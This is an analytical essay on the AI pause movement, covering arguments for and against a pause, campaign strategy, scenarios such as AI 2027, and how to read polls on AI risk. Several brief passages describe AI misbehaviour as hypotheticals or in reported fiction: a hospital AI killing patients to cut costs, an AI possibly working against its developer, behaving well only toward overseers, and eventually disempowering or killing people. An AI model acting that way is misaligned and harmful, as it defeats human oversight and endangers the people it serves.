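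### One sentence on extinction

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, along with hundreds of other researchers and public figures. The heads of the three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They could do so partly because the statement proposed no policy, so a company could agree that extinction mattered and continue training larger models.

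Like the 2015 letter, the statement asked for so little that people with different plans could sign it, but this time the message was only about extinction. Some of the most respected researchers in the field gave the warning themselves, which weakened Karnofsky's old worry that publicity would turn their profession hostile. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said within days that his government was looking at the issue very carefully, and in November Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

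The leading companies ignored the letter's demand but signed the statement because it demanded nothing of them. This left advocates with an awkward choice between making demands and winning the companies' support.

### Elmore's case for campaigning

Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, had begun organising protests for a pause, and other campaigners had founded a group called PauseAI that spring. Elmore argued for protests in the *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, the series West arranged on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists.

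Her case began with public opinion. Advocates had stayed quiet partly because they expected ridicule, but polls after the letter suggested most Americans already wanted AI development to go slowly. She told the YouTuber Rob Miles that she had cried when she saw them, because they meant the field was no longer alone.

Elmore also argued that campaigning was neglected. In her view, AI safety specialists had learned to work privately when their subject was not respectable, and had kept the habit after conditions changed. She argued that campaigns cost little and that, because they need different skills from research, they would attract new people instead of taking researchers from their work. She offered herself as an example, since she had not worked on AI safety before.

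Drawing on her years in animal welfare, she then claimed that the outside game would strengthen the inside game. The Humane League both negotiates with food companies and protests against them, while more radical activists break into farms at night and film the animals. Companies concede to the negotiators partly to avoid worse publicity. AI companies might likewise welcome outside inspection of their models if the public distrusted the companies, whereas in 2023 inspectors had to worry about losing access. A loud demand for a pause would also make licensing or mandatory testing look moderate.

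Finally, she defended the slogan. "Align AI" means little to most people, and "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. "Pause AI" is easy to remember and, she thought, hard to misread in a harmful way. It appeals to people who worry about jobs or misinformation as well as to those who fear extinction. It also moves the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that their systems were safe before they continued. The campaigners' job was to show what the public wanted, and legislators would work out the details and write the law.

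Elmore wanted a worldwide halt that would last until it was safe to go on, which was much more than the letter had requested. She thought this was feasible because training the largest models took scarce chips that came mostly from Nvidia.

Her historical evidence was weaker. She cited the campaigns for women's suffrage and the prohibition of alcohol, and the work of Mothers Against Drunk Driving. These campaigns all won, so Yudkowsky's old warning that people forget the many failures applies to them. Her answer was that even a small chance of success would be worth a lot when so few people were trying. She also admitted a serious risk that if Donald Trump said he wanted to pause AI, his opponents might come to hate the idea overnight. She thought AI would become a partisan issue whether or not safety advocates campaigned, and that a broad coalition was the best protection.

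### Could a pause backfire?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, opposed a pause itself in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She distinguished the pause advocates would design from the one governments would actually adopt, which she thought would probably leave out some countries. Careless researchers would then move to those countries or work illegally at home. The pause would also confine safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, and she thought research on weak models had gone badly in the past.

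Belrose also argued that a pause, though meant to give society more time, could turn a gradual takeoff into a fast one. Few proposals for a pause included a ban on better computer chips, and she estimated that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If the pause then ended suddenly, developers could use all that power at once, which advocates call a hardware overhang.

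The size of the overhang depends heavily on the length of the pause. At Belrose's own rate, hardware improves by about 15 per cent in six months, which is too little to count as a sudden leap. The objection is much stronger against the long pause that Elmore wanted. She accepted that the overhang was a real danger, but thought the extra time for safety research outweighed it and that governments might also restrict chip production.

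Belrose was also more optimistic than Elmore about safety. Engineers can inspect and adjust every connection in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain, and she thought training had already made chatbots fairly well behaved. Critics answered that a system might behave well towards people who have power over it while pursuing different goals. The participants never settled this point, although much of the rest of the debate depended on it, since anyone who thinks the technical work is going well has little reason to interrupt it.

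Scott Alexander summed up the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023). All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month pause, even though many people had signed the letter calling for it. Alexander described the letter as a compromise that people had signed to express support for other positions. He also reported that companies would need more than six months to prepare their next large models anyway, so a pause that started at once might change nothing.

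Some participants therefore wanted to wait. They argued that safety research works better with stronger models to study, so the best time for a pause would be just before AI became dangerous, and it should last no longer than the lead over less careful rivals. Elmore replied that nobody could tell where that point was. A pause that late would also be fragile, since a single violation could be fatal, and nobody could time a political victory so precisely. Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried that a pause might never end, and pointed to supposedly temporary bans that had become permanent. Alexander thought a future without AI would probably be grim. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 per cent, but without AI he saw a chance of more than 50 per cent that civilisation would end or be in steep decline within a century.

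*We're not ready*, a post about pausing and responsible development, tentatively judges that a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders, was patchily enforced, and had no effect on chips or algorithms. Such a pause could easily end when the other party took power.

### Conditional pauses and public pressure

Astral Codex Ten also cites an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory who wanted pauses to depend on test results. Companies would test each new system for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself to other computers and surviving there without help. If a system did too well, the company would have to stop until it could show that the danger was under control. Most people can agree not to build something clearly dangerous, and such a rule would not force anyone to give up current work.

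The researcher also argued against creating public pressure for a pause, even though it would get more done. A campaign message has room for about five words, too few to explain a conditional policy, so the public would demand a simple ban. Companies would then choose safety work for how it looked rather than how good it was, and their public relations departments might displace their research teams. The researcher cited environmental politics as a warning, since governments had banned plastic straws and activists had opposed nuclear power. Controversy might also make politicians less able to act.

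The objection rests on the belief that the best safety research happens inside the companies and that they are broadly trying to do it well. Elmore did not trust the companies that far. She thought people who worked quietly with them had already become too friendly to their interests, and that the companies would tell the public what to think if advocates stayed out of politics. The researcher accepted that protesters could make an extreme demand while negotiators used the pressure to win a better policy, but expected this to work only where the right policy was fairly clear.

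Miles raised a more personal difficulty in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* (2023). He had come to think a pause would be better than no pause, but he was not convinced that campaigning for one would improve the world, because political actions so often backfire. He felt almost dishonest shouting for a policy that he thought had at least a 20 per cent chance of making things worse. He also feared that people who simplify a message to persuade others end up believing the simple version. He had carried a sign at the September protest outside Meta that read only "Careful Now".

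Elmore answered that a slogan can be vague and still true. People who hear "Pause AI" mainly learn that AI is dangerous and that they can support a solution. But her own experience suggested that even a simple message is hard to get across. The protest had asked Meta not to publish its model weights, the files that let anyone run and modify an AI system. She had thought this was simple, but many people misunderstood it, and someone on Twitter implied that she was racist for supposedly claiming that foreign companies could not build equally powerful models. Vaughan had warned in 2017 that ideas lose their meaning as they spread, and people misunderstood the demand at Meta before it had spread far.

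By the end, Miles was more suspicious of his distaste for activism, which he thought many people in the field shared. He still did not want to campaign himself, but he wanted somebody to do it.

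## What role strategists give public pressure in a gradual takeoff

The 2023 debate was mostly about whether a pause would be good policy, but people who wanted one also had to explain how public worry could bring it about. They usually argue that in a gradual takeoff, AI systems too weak to cause a catastrophe would still change people's lives and sometimes frighten them. Organisers would turn worried people into a constituency. Politicians who already had private doubts about AI could then act on them with less risk to their careers, and would pass a law or sign a treaty.

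Campaigners say that politicians have heard the arguments but lack a reason to act on them. PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026. PauseAI reported that one member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. It concluded that politicians like her need voters who write to them about AI and will remember the issue at the next election. Her request is weak evidence for this, because a politician who asks campaigners for more public support may just be turning them down politely.

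### From visible AI to organised voters

Early in 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that insulted and threatened some of its users. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay on how advocates should use such episodes, describes two sceptics who grew more worried around that time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, still doubted that chatbots were intelligent, but he was alarmed that Microsoft and OpenAI had released theirs so quickly, because this pushed Google to hurry too. Russ Roberts, who hosts the podcast EconTalk, seemed largely persuaded by the case for existential risk. These are anecdotes, and the essay notes that nobody had systematically counted such changes of mind. Roberts had also just interviewed a guest who explained the risk well, so the chatbot may have had little to do with his change of view.

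People may support rules on AI even if they don't fear a catastrophe. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a consultancy's study of campaign messages, found that respondents supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch" that would let companies turn AI off in a crisis. But approving of a policy in a survey takes little effort, so the results don't show that respondents would vote or campaign for these policies.

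AI still ranks low among the issues the public considers important, but it seems to be rising. In January 2026 the American polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 American presidential election. He concedes that this will sound absurd to most Americans, since AI did not appear in Gallup's latest poll on the country's most important issues. He expects AI to cause disruption much sooner than people think, so anyone who expects slower change has little reason to accept his forecast.

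Strong public concern does not produce organised pressure by itself. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign in 1964 to register black voters in Mississippi. All of them believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in knowing other participants and having organised before, and less in the strength of their conviction. PauseAI therefore wants its local leaders to recruit people they know and train them to recruit others. Writing to a senator takes far less courage than joining Freedom Summer did, so advertising might be enough to produce letters, but it is less likely to produce people who will run a local group for years.

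### What organised voters could do

Strategists want to use a constituency in several ways, one of which is to counter lobbying. AI companies have a lot of money at stake and can employ people to visit politicians every week, while the public's interest in safety is spread over millions of people who each do very little. An adviser may persuade a politician in private, but lobbyists may talk her out of it a month later. She is less likely to give way if thousands of her voters will notice. PauseAI says voters' letters need not be well argued, because politicians mostly look at how many people wrote.

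In May 2026, Fortune (2026) described something like this as already happening. Donald Trump was considering a government review of AI models before their release, and Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, supported a bill to protect consumers from the higher electricity prices that new data centres cause. Fortune attributed both moves to growing public concern. Even if that is right, politicians respond to the specific concerns voters raise, which may be about electricity bills, and the Florida bill does nothing about existential risk.

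Campaigners can also pressure AI companies directly. A guest on Wiblin's podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours said that public approval affects what policymakers prioritise and that companies have reason to fear a "techlash". A company can change its plans faster than a legislature can pass a bill. But the companies most likely to listen are those that already worry about safety, and if they alone slow down, their less careful rivals gain ground. A law that covers every developer avoids this problem within one country.

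The same problem between countries calls for a treaty, and a government needs support at home to sign one and keep to it. PauseAI thinks a treaty to pause AI would need a visible public mandate, broad agreement among experts and leaders, political will in several major powers, a workable plan for checking compliance, and people ready to exploit a sudden event. PauseAI offers to build the public support and leaves the technical plan to others.

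Countries have agreed on restraint before without much public pressure, as they did on human cloning. Campaigners reply that companies and governments want AI far more than anyone wanted cloned people, so leaders will need more pressure this time. This is plausible, but the pressure has to come in more than one country. PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia by the middle of 2026, and Chinese citizens cannot vote out their leaders.

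### Warning shots and windows of opportunity

Political scientists have long observed that policy can stay the same for years and then change quickly after a shock, which they call a "focusing event". Many people in AI safety hope that a warning shot will be such an event, and that a small disaster will alarm the public and lead to new laws.

Elmore, by then the head of PauseAI US, finds this hope callous and naive. She asks readers to imagine that an AI system in charge of hospital equipment kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it judges that this will reduce costs and suffering. The news would come from one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, lawyers would protect their clients, and a grieving family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have settled on another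 explanation or lost interest. Some people might ask whether doctors should have kept those patients alive.

Elmore's example of a warning shot that worked is ChatGPT, although it killed nobody. She knew the arguments of linguists who thought a machine could not learn to converse without built-in rules of grammar. When she saw one do it, she concluded that AI beyond human level would arrive in her lifetime, and within months she had left her job to campaign. Other people used the same chatbot without reaching that conclusion, and she thinks the difference lay in what she had believed beforehand. She therefore wants campaigners to teach people, before anything goes wrong, that developers are building systems they do not understand, and that when one causes harm they should stop until they know why. Teaching this general view is more useful than describing a single detailed scenario, because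 the real incident will probably look different.

The essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that the concept of a warning shot makes sense. If an incident does great harm, people call it a disaster. If it does little, they can treat it as a bug that has since been fixed. People therefore call an event a warning shot only if it has already convinced them of the danger. Bing Chat's threats soon became a joke because everyone knew it could not carry them out. Likewise, some people think the near misses of the Cold War show how close the world came to nuclear war, while others think they show that the safeguards worked. Engineers call a version of this "the normalisation of deviance", in which staff see a fault many times without an accident and stop treating it as a fault.

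This is a good reason not to count on warning shots, but it does not show that they never work. Nuclear accidents changed policy in several countries, arguably more than their harm justified. An incident can move people without being good evidence for existential risk if it makes the danger feel real and people blame the right thing. If they blame terrorists, China, or a careless hospital, they may decide that their own country needs better AI quickly. Much therefore depends on who explains the event on television in the first few days. In 2025, one strategist thought that nobody in AI safety could yet do that job well.

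Some people think accidents are more useful to engineers than to campaigners. Governments already want aircraft to be safe, and investigators still study each crash because it reveals failures that nobody had predicted. Developers could learn from AI accidents in the same way, provided people survive and are able to investigate, which would not be the case after an existential catastrophe.

A scare can also divide the public. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* cites climate change as a warning, because roughly half of the American public became more sceptical that people were causing it even as evidence and expert opinion converged. The essay recommends patience and humility. Someone who says humanity is 99 per cent certain to die may have reasoned carefully from several assumptions, but listeners who hear only the number will assume he is mad.

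AI was still less partisan than most issues when the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24 per cent answered "about the same", the largest share for any of the eight. The centre suggests that AI may be too new for the parties to have taken sides, in which case the advantage of low partisanship could disappear as AI becomes more salient.

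### The "valley of doom"

Frightened governments do not always slow down AI development. One strategist imagines a graph of how safe the world is against how "awake" the American government is to AGI, with a dip he calls the "valley of doom".

On the left of the graph, officials pay little attention to AGI. Public unease can still slow AI there, much as it slowed genetically modified crops in Europe, because voters who fear for their jobs or their children may win rules that make AI harder to sell. At the far right of the graph, leaders understand that AI itself could kill everyone, and they stop it. In between, leaders believe that AGI will bring decisive military power but see China as the threat, so they try to build it first. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. It failed even though officials understood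 the danger, because each side feared the other more than the bomb.

The strategist also considers a national security argument for restraint. If any country's superintelligence would threaten all the others, a government might agree to a ban out of self-interest. He thinks this argument is fragile because it fails if officials believe that their own data centres are safe from attack, or that China has hidden ones.

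The graph is a rough guide at best. He admits that "awake" combines several things, including belief in superintelligence and fear of it, and nobody has measured where a government stands on the scale. His argument still improves on the old worry that publicity would speed up AI. Campaigners who tell people only that AI will be very powerful may push a government into the valley. They also have to convince people that it is dangerous whoever builds it.

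Ordinary worries have a different weakness. People who fear unemployment object when companies deploy AI, but they may not care what a laboratory trains for its own use. Rules that made AI harder to sell would then slow its spread through the economy while laboratories kept developing it out of public view.

### Public opinion in *AI 2027*

In the best-known forecast of such a race, the public plays a large but mostly unsuccessful part. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over AI research. Late in 2026, 10,000 people join a protest against AI in Washington. By July 2027, 25 per cent of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60 per cent disapprove. The White House knows that AI is unpopular but is more afraid of losing to China. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, points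 to the booming stock market and carries on.

OpenBrain meanwhile keeps its best systems for its own use. The public first hears of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, in October 2027, when a whistleblower gives the New York Times a memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against the company. In the enormous backlash that follows, one American in five names AI as the country's most important problem, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In November, China's leader offers major concessions in return for a treaty. Most Americans favour talks, but the president thinks America is winning and refuses. By mid-2030, AI has killed almost everyone.

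In this story, nearly every step the campaigners expect happens except the last. People see weaker AI, worry about it and make it a political liability. But a committee of ten makes the crucial decision, when the rival Chinese project is two months behind, the next federal election is more than a year away and no treaty is ready to sign. Public anger does help create the committee, and two members could have reversed the vote by changing sides. The story also has an alternative ending in which people slow down, which starts from the same point, after the same backlash.

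AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but its writers chose what happens, so the scenario is not evidence that events will go this way. The writers say their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. When they published it, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, and their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario is still useful to campaigners because it shows how much public anger a government could withstand if it believed it was in a race.

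### How far AI moves while a law passes

The imaginary Congress runs out of time, and how much time a real one has depends partly on how quickly AI improves. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the coding tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would need. According to METR's figures, as reported in *AI 2027*, that length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that.

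Suppose a law takes T months to pass and come into force, and the length of task doubles every d months. In that time it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

If a law takes twelve months to make and the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, AI can do tasks eight times as long by the time the law is finished. AI that could handle a one-hour task when work on the law began can then handle one that takes a full working day. If the doubling time is seven months, tasks are about 3.3 times as long, so one hour becomes about three and a quarter hours.

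PauseAI hopes its movement can reach critical mass in two to three years. If legislation then takes another year, the whole process would take three to four years.

| Months until the law takes effect | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 | 64 times | 11 times |
| 36 | 512 times | 35 times |
| 48 | 4,096 times | 116 times |

If AI systems can do one-hour tasks when organisers begin, then at the faster rate they could do tasks that take about thirteen working weeks when a law arrives three years later, or about two working years if it arrives after four. A campaign that begins only once the public is alarmed may therefore lead to a law regulating a very different technology from the one that prompted it.

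The sum leaves out a good deal. A system that can do tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous, and coding tests are tidier than most real work. The trend could slow down or speed up, so a figure as large as 4,096 deserves little trust. Companies may also have stronger systems in-house than the ones outsiders test. Most importantly, some laws become outdated faster than others. A ban on one particular feature may be obsolete when it takes effect, but a law that makes companies test every new model, or lets an agency halt training, applies just as well to systems that lawmakers never imagined. Campaigners who expect fast progress should ask for this second kind of law.

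### How the public could lose its influence

Even a well-written law has little effect if nobody outside an AI company knows what it has built. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain has promised to let Britain's AI safety institute examine its models before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to customers, so the British learn nothing about the systems it uses internally. Governments could require companies to report on the systems they train, whether or not they sell them, and protect employees who reveal a danger. Both measures need to be in place before companies start keeping their most capable models internal, and the public is more likely to demand them while it can still see what AI does.

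Economic dependence may also weaken public pressure. Once hospitals, banks and armies run on AI, a government that threatens its suppliers puts itself at risk. In the scenario, officials rely so heavily on their AI advisers that losing them would feel like working without a laptop and without their closest friend. But dependence is a much stronger argument against switching AI off than against a pause, which would stop companies from building more powerful systems while letting people keep using the ones they have. Dependence does give companies and investors a larger stake in the next model and more money to oppose a pause.

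Finally, people could lose their influence without any dramatic event, which researchers call "gradual disempowerment". Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines fill those roles, a strike would do a government little harm. People could still vote, but they might rely on AI for most of what they know about politics. In *AI 2027*, most people live on a generous state income by 2029, and AI has captured political institutions so thoroughly that people could not resist if they wanted to. Nobody resists much anyway, because earlier warnings about AI and bioweapons or disinformation never came true, and people now see the doubters as cranks.

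If this is right, public pressure is worth most now and will be worth less every year.

### Pause now, or save the demand for later?

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose accounts of how superhuman AI might develop have influenced the field, thinks an early pause would be a mistake. He told 80,000 Hours that he would have supported the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, but not the letter calling for a six-month pause.

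Shulman's main reason, which some participants in the 2023 debate shared, is that a delay of the same length improves safety more if it comes later. He expects progress to accelerate enormously once AI can automate AI research. At about the same time, systems may become able to hack the servers they run on or undermine nuclear deterrence. Giving engineers six months rather than two to make a system safe could then matter a great deal. He also expects far more political support for strong measures once AI's abilities are obvious.

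Shulman fears that an early pause would use up the chance of a later one. Any company or country that paused alone would fall behind, especially under the 2023 letter, which covered the training of large models but let everyone go on building chip factories and data centres. He wants whoever is in front at the critical moment to have a large enough lead to spend six or twelve months on safety, and an early pause could shrink that lead.

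Finally, he argues that advocates have limited political capital and should use it on policies that add a lot of safety and annoy their opponents relatively little. A pause annoys opponents intensely, and he thinks its benefits would be small or even negative. He makes an exception for a binding international agreement that all the great powers support. Otherwise, he prefers research on making AI safe, and rules that let governments see what companies are training and step in if the companies cut corners.

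That exception covers PauseAI's ultimate goal, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Shulman and PauseAI could both welcome a treaty but disagree about whether demanding one now helps bring it about.

Campaigners give the same answer about timing that Elmore gave in 2023, and add that people need years to get used to an unfamiliar idea, so an alarming incident will lead them to support a pause only if they have already heard of one. Some also reject the comparison of political will with capital. They think it is more like a skill, and that a government that has paused AI once will find it easier the second time. Covid suggests otherwise, since lockdowns became so unpopular that governments may struggle to impose them again. But lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas most people would hardly notice if a few companies stopped training new models. They would notice more if their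 jobs or pensions had come to depend on those companies' growth.

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, the journalist Ezra Klein suggested a different demand, that Congress tell companies what they must achieve before they release a product. He did not think "we're going to slow you down" was a winning political position. Requiring companies to explain how their systems reach their answers would still slow them down considerably, because they did not yet know how to do it. Such a requirement is easier to defend to voters than a halt with no obvious end, but it would miss any system that a company keeps for its own use unless it also covered training or internal use.

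Shulman's case is much stronger against an early pause than against early organising, which does not use up any country's lead over China. His plan relies on governments acting quickly when the evidence becomes clear, and if a constituency takes two or three years to build, organising has to start well before then. But people join a campaign because they want what it demands, and a movement that has spent three years calling for an immediate pause will not easily agree to wait, or to settle for reporting rules.

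## What polls on AI risk measure, 2018 to 2026

Since 2023, advocates who tell politicians that voters want AI slowed down have mostly used polls as evidence. In September 2026, one American poll found that 73 per cent of adults were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, while voters in another ranked AI last of 13 issues. These results can both be true, because the first poll measured opinion and the second measured something closer to salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with others.

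### How advocates came to use polls

In June 2018, YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who were studying public opinion rather than campaigning. The AI safety field still avoided the public at the time. Eighty-two per cent of respondents agreed that robots and AI require careful management. Only 41 per cent supported developing AI, and 22 per cent opposed it.

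After the pause letter of March 2023, pollsters had a specific proposal to ask about. In April, Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, surveyed 2,444 American adults and estimated that 51 per cent supported a pause on AI research and 25 per cent opposed one. YouGov's polls put support at about 60 per cent. In the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, which tracks attitudes to AI, 69 per cent supported a six-month pause. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain its lower figure.

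The AI Policy Institute, which Daniel Colson founded in 2023, used polls to persuade politicians that voters wanted regulation. In its polls that year, 76 per cent of voters worried that AI could threaten human existence and 82 per cent wanted development to go slowly. When asked to choose, 72 per cent preferred slowing AI down and 8 per cent preferred speeding it up.

By autumn 2026 large news organisations were asking similar questions. In a poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The 73 per cent figure on human survival comes from a national survey of adults, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial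 Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September. In the same survey, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

Much of the apparent rise in concern between the AIMS and AP-NORC surveys could come from how they treated people with no opinion. The share saying AI development was too fast was 49 per cent in AIMS in 2023 and 15 points higher in AP-NORC's later poll. But 19 per cent of AIMS respondents were uncertain, while AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. Among AIMS respondents who gave a definite answer, 60 per cent said "too fast", which reduces the rise to four points. This correction is rough, because uncertain people might not answer like the rest if pressed.

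### Sampling error and wording

For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, pollsters usually calculate the margin of error as

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points. The formula covers only error from chance in who is sampled. It assumes random selection, but many polls use online panels that people volunteer to join.

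Wording often matters more. In the AIMS survey, 71 per cent of respondents supported government regulation that slows AI development when asked if they supported it, and 37 per cent opposed it when asked if they opposed it. Nobody can sensibly do both, yet the figures add up to 108 per cent. Some respondents were probably agreeing with whatever statement they were shown, which researchers call acquiescence.

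A question with balanced answers reduces this problem. In February and March 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 people whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-five per cent said too little, 26 per cent about right and 8 per cent too much. In October the pollster Navigator asked whether people wanted more or less regulation, and 66 per cent wanted more while 12 per cent wanted less. Advocates can therefore say with some confidence that about two-thirds of Americans want more regulation, although these answers do not show what kind.

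Another weakness is that many questions include no drawbacks. In the Quinnipiac survey, 91 per cent thought it important for the United States to set up "guardrails" for AI, a word few people would object to. Support for independent standards was almost as high when the question included slower development, so that prospect seems to deter few people. Most respondents would also expect the burden of slower development to fall on companies.

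Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which 80 per cent of 1,001 registered voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, and 20 per cent preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The question made the choice harder by including the main argument against slowing down. But "careful" is a flattering word, and some respondents may have thought that America could be careful and stay ahead.

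Support for a policy also depends on which alternatives a poll offers, because people can approve of one option and still prefer another. *On Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reported that 80 per cent of Americans favoured a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. When Navigator let people choose the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, only 33 per cent chose a new federal agency, while 48 per cent chose independent experts outside government and industry.

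The Maryland surveys covered 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. They found agreement between the parties on nearly every policy they tested, partly because the researchers chose policies on which earlier polls had already found such agreement. The results therefore show that Americans share some views on AI policy, but not how widely they agree across AI policy as a whole. One popular proposal would make companies pass a government test before using AI to decide on loans, insurance claims or job applications, which someone can support without having any view on superintelligence.

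### Opinions formed on the spot

People often answer survey questions they have never thought about. When the AIMS survey asked how many years it would take to create artificial general intelligence, without defining the term, 34 per cent said it already existed. Many of them had probably guessed quickly at what the term meant. In October 2026, 65 per cent of Americans did not know who Sam Altman was and 83 per cent did not know who Dario Amodei was, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

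Such opinions can change with a single sentence. When the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, told voters that modern data centres recycle their water, net support for the centres (supporters minus opponents) rose by 31 points. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) tested voters' responses to an argument for building more data centres and two replies to it. A promise to protect consumers and make technology companies pay their share beat the argument by 44 points, while a call to slow or stop construction beat it by only 4. A campaigner could cite either result as the public's view of data centres.

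In that survey, conducted in December 2025, 32 per cent of voters opposed a data centre in their own community, 36 per cent supported one and 32 per cent were unsure. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported that opposition had reached 58 per cent by September 2026. The share who were "strongly opposed" had risen from 17 to 36 per cent. Strong answers are better evidence of settled opinions than a bare majority is, so a new argument would probably sway voters less now.

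Views of AI itself remain less settled. In September Navigator found 42 per cent favourable and 51 per cent unfavourable, a net score of −9. In the first week of October the net score was +1. If both polls had 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about eight points, since all four percentages have sampling error. The ten-point rise is therefore probably real, though it only just exceeds that margin. Among men aged 55 and over the score rose by 22 points, but that figure is less certain because the group is much smaller.

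### Sponsors with a stake

In November 2025 Congress was considering preemption, a federal rule that bars or overrides AI laws made by US states, and both sides published polls. TechNet (2025), a lobby group for technology companies, announced that the "vast majority" of Americans thought state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI. In its poll, 68 per cent of voters agreed with a longer statement, that these authorities may lack the knowledge to find security weaknesses and should not set standards. Voters who doubted the authorities' expertise but still wanted them to set standards had no good way to answer.

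Demand Progress' *Poll* (2025) gave the opposite impression. Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November for the group, which was campaigning against preemption. The poll found that 70 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose a preemption bill. The headline finding left out Republicans because the group wanted to pressure Democratic leaders.

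Polls by organisations with no stake in the dispute suggest that voters had no firm view on who should oversee AI. When Fox News asked in December, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. A few months later, 52 per cent told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the federal government should take the lead. People who prefer federal leadership could also support letting states pass their own laws until Congress acts.

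A sponsor's interest in a result is a reason to look at the question before the percentage, though it does not make the result false. Results that disappoint the sponsor deserve more trust, and the poll that placed AI last of 13 issues is an example. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that Alex Bores's new organisation commissioned it. Bores had just lost a race for Congress in which the AI industry opposed him, and he would have preferred to hear that voters cared a great deal about AI.

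### How to read "68 per cent back the bill"

On 10 September 2026 the progressive news site Common Dreams published *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). The bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence. To campaigners who had spent three years asking for a pause, the result looked like proof that they had persuaded the public.

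The headline omits who paid for the poll and what it asked. Both matter, as the polls on preemption show. Hardly any voters have read the bill, so the 68 per cent were judging the pollster's description of it. A description that begins with warnings from company insiders will win more support than one that begins with China's progress. If the pollster mentioned Sanders, some respondents were also judging him as a famous left-wing senator. The timing may also have raised support, because a researcher at Anthropic had resigned two days earlier with a public warning about losing control of AI.

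The bill also combines two measures, so a single yes-or-no question can count people as supporters of the whole bill when they want only one part of it. Some may want to ban superintelligence, which does not yet exist, while keeping the ordinary progress that gives them better chatbots. Others may want a short halt but no permanent ban.

Quinnipiac's survey later that month suggests that results depend partly on which answers are available. It offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Only 30 per cent said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 per cent said they should slow down. This is compatible with the 68 per cent, since the questions were different and people may accept a stronger measure than the one they like best. But it suggests that many supporters of the bill would prefer a milder option if offered one.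 A campaigner could fairly say that most voters approve of a pause when someone describes one to them, and that about three in ten choose a halt over the alternatives.

### What people fear

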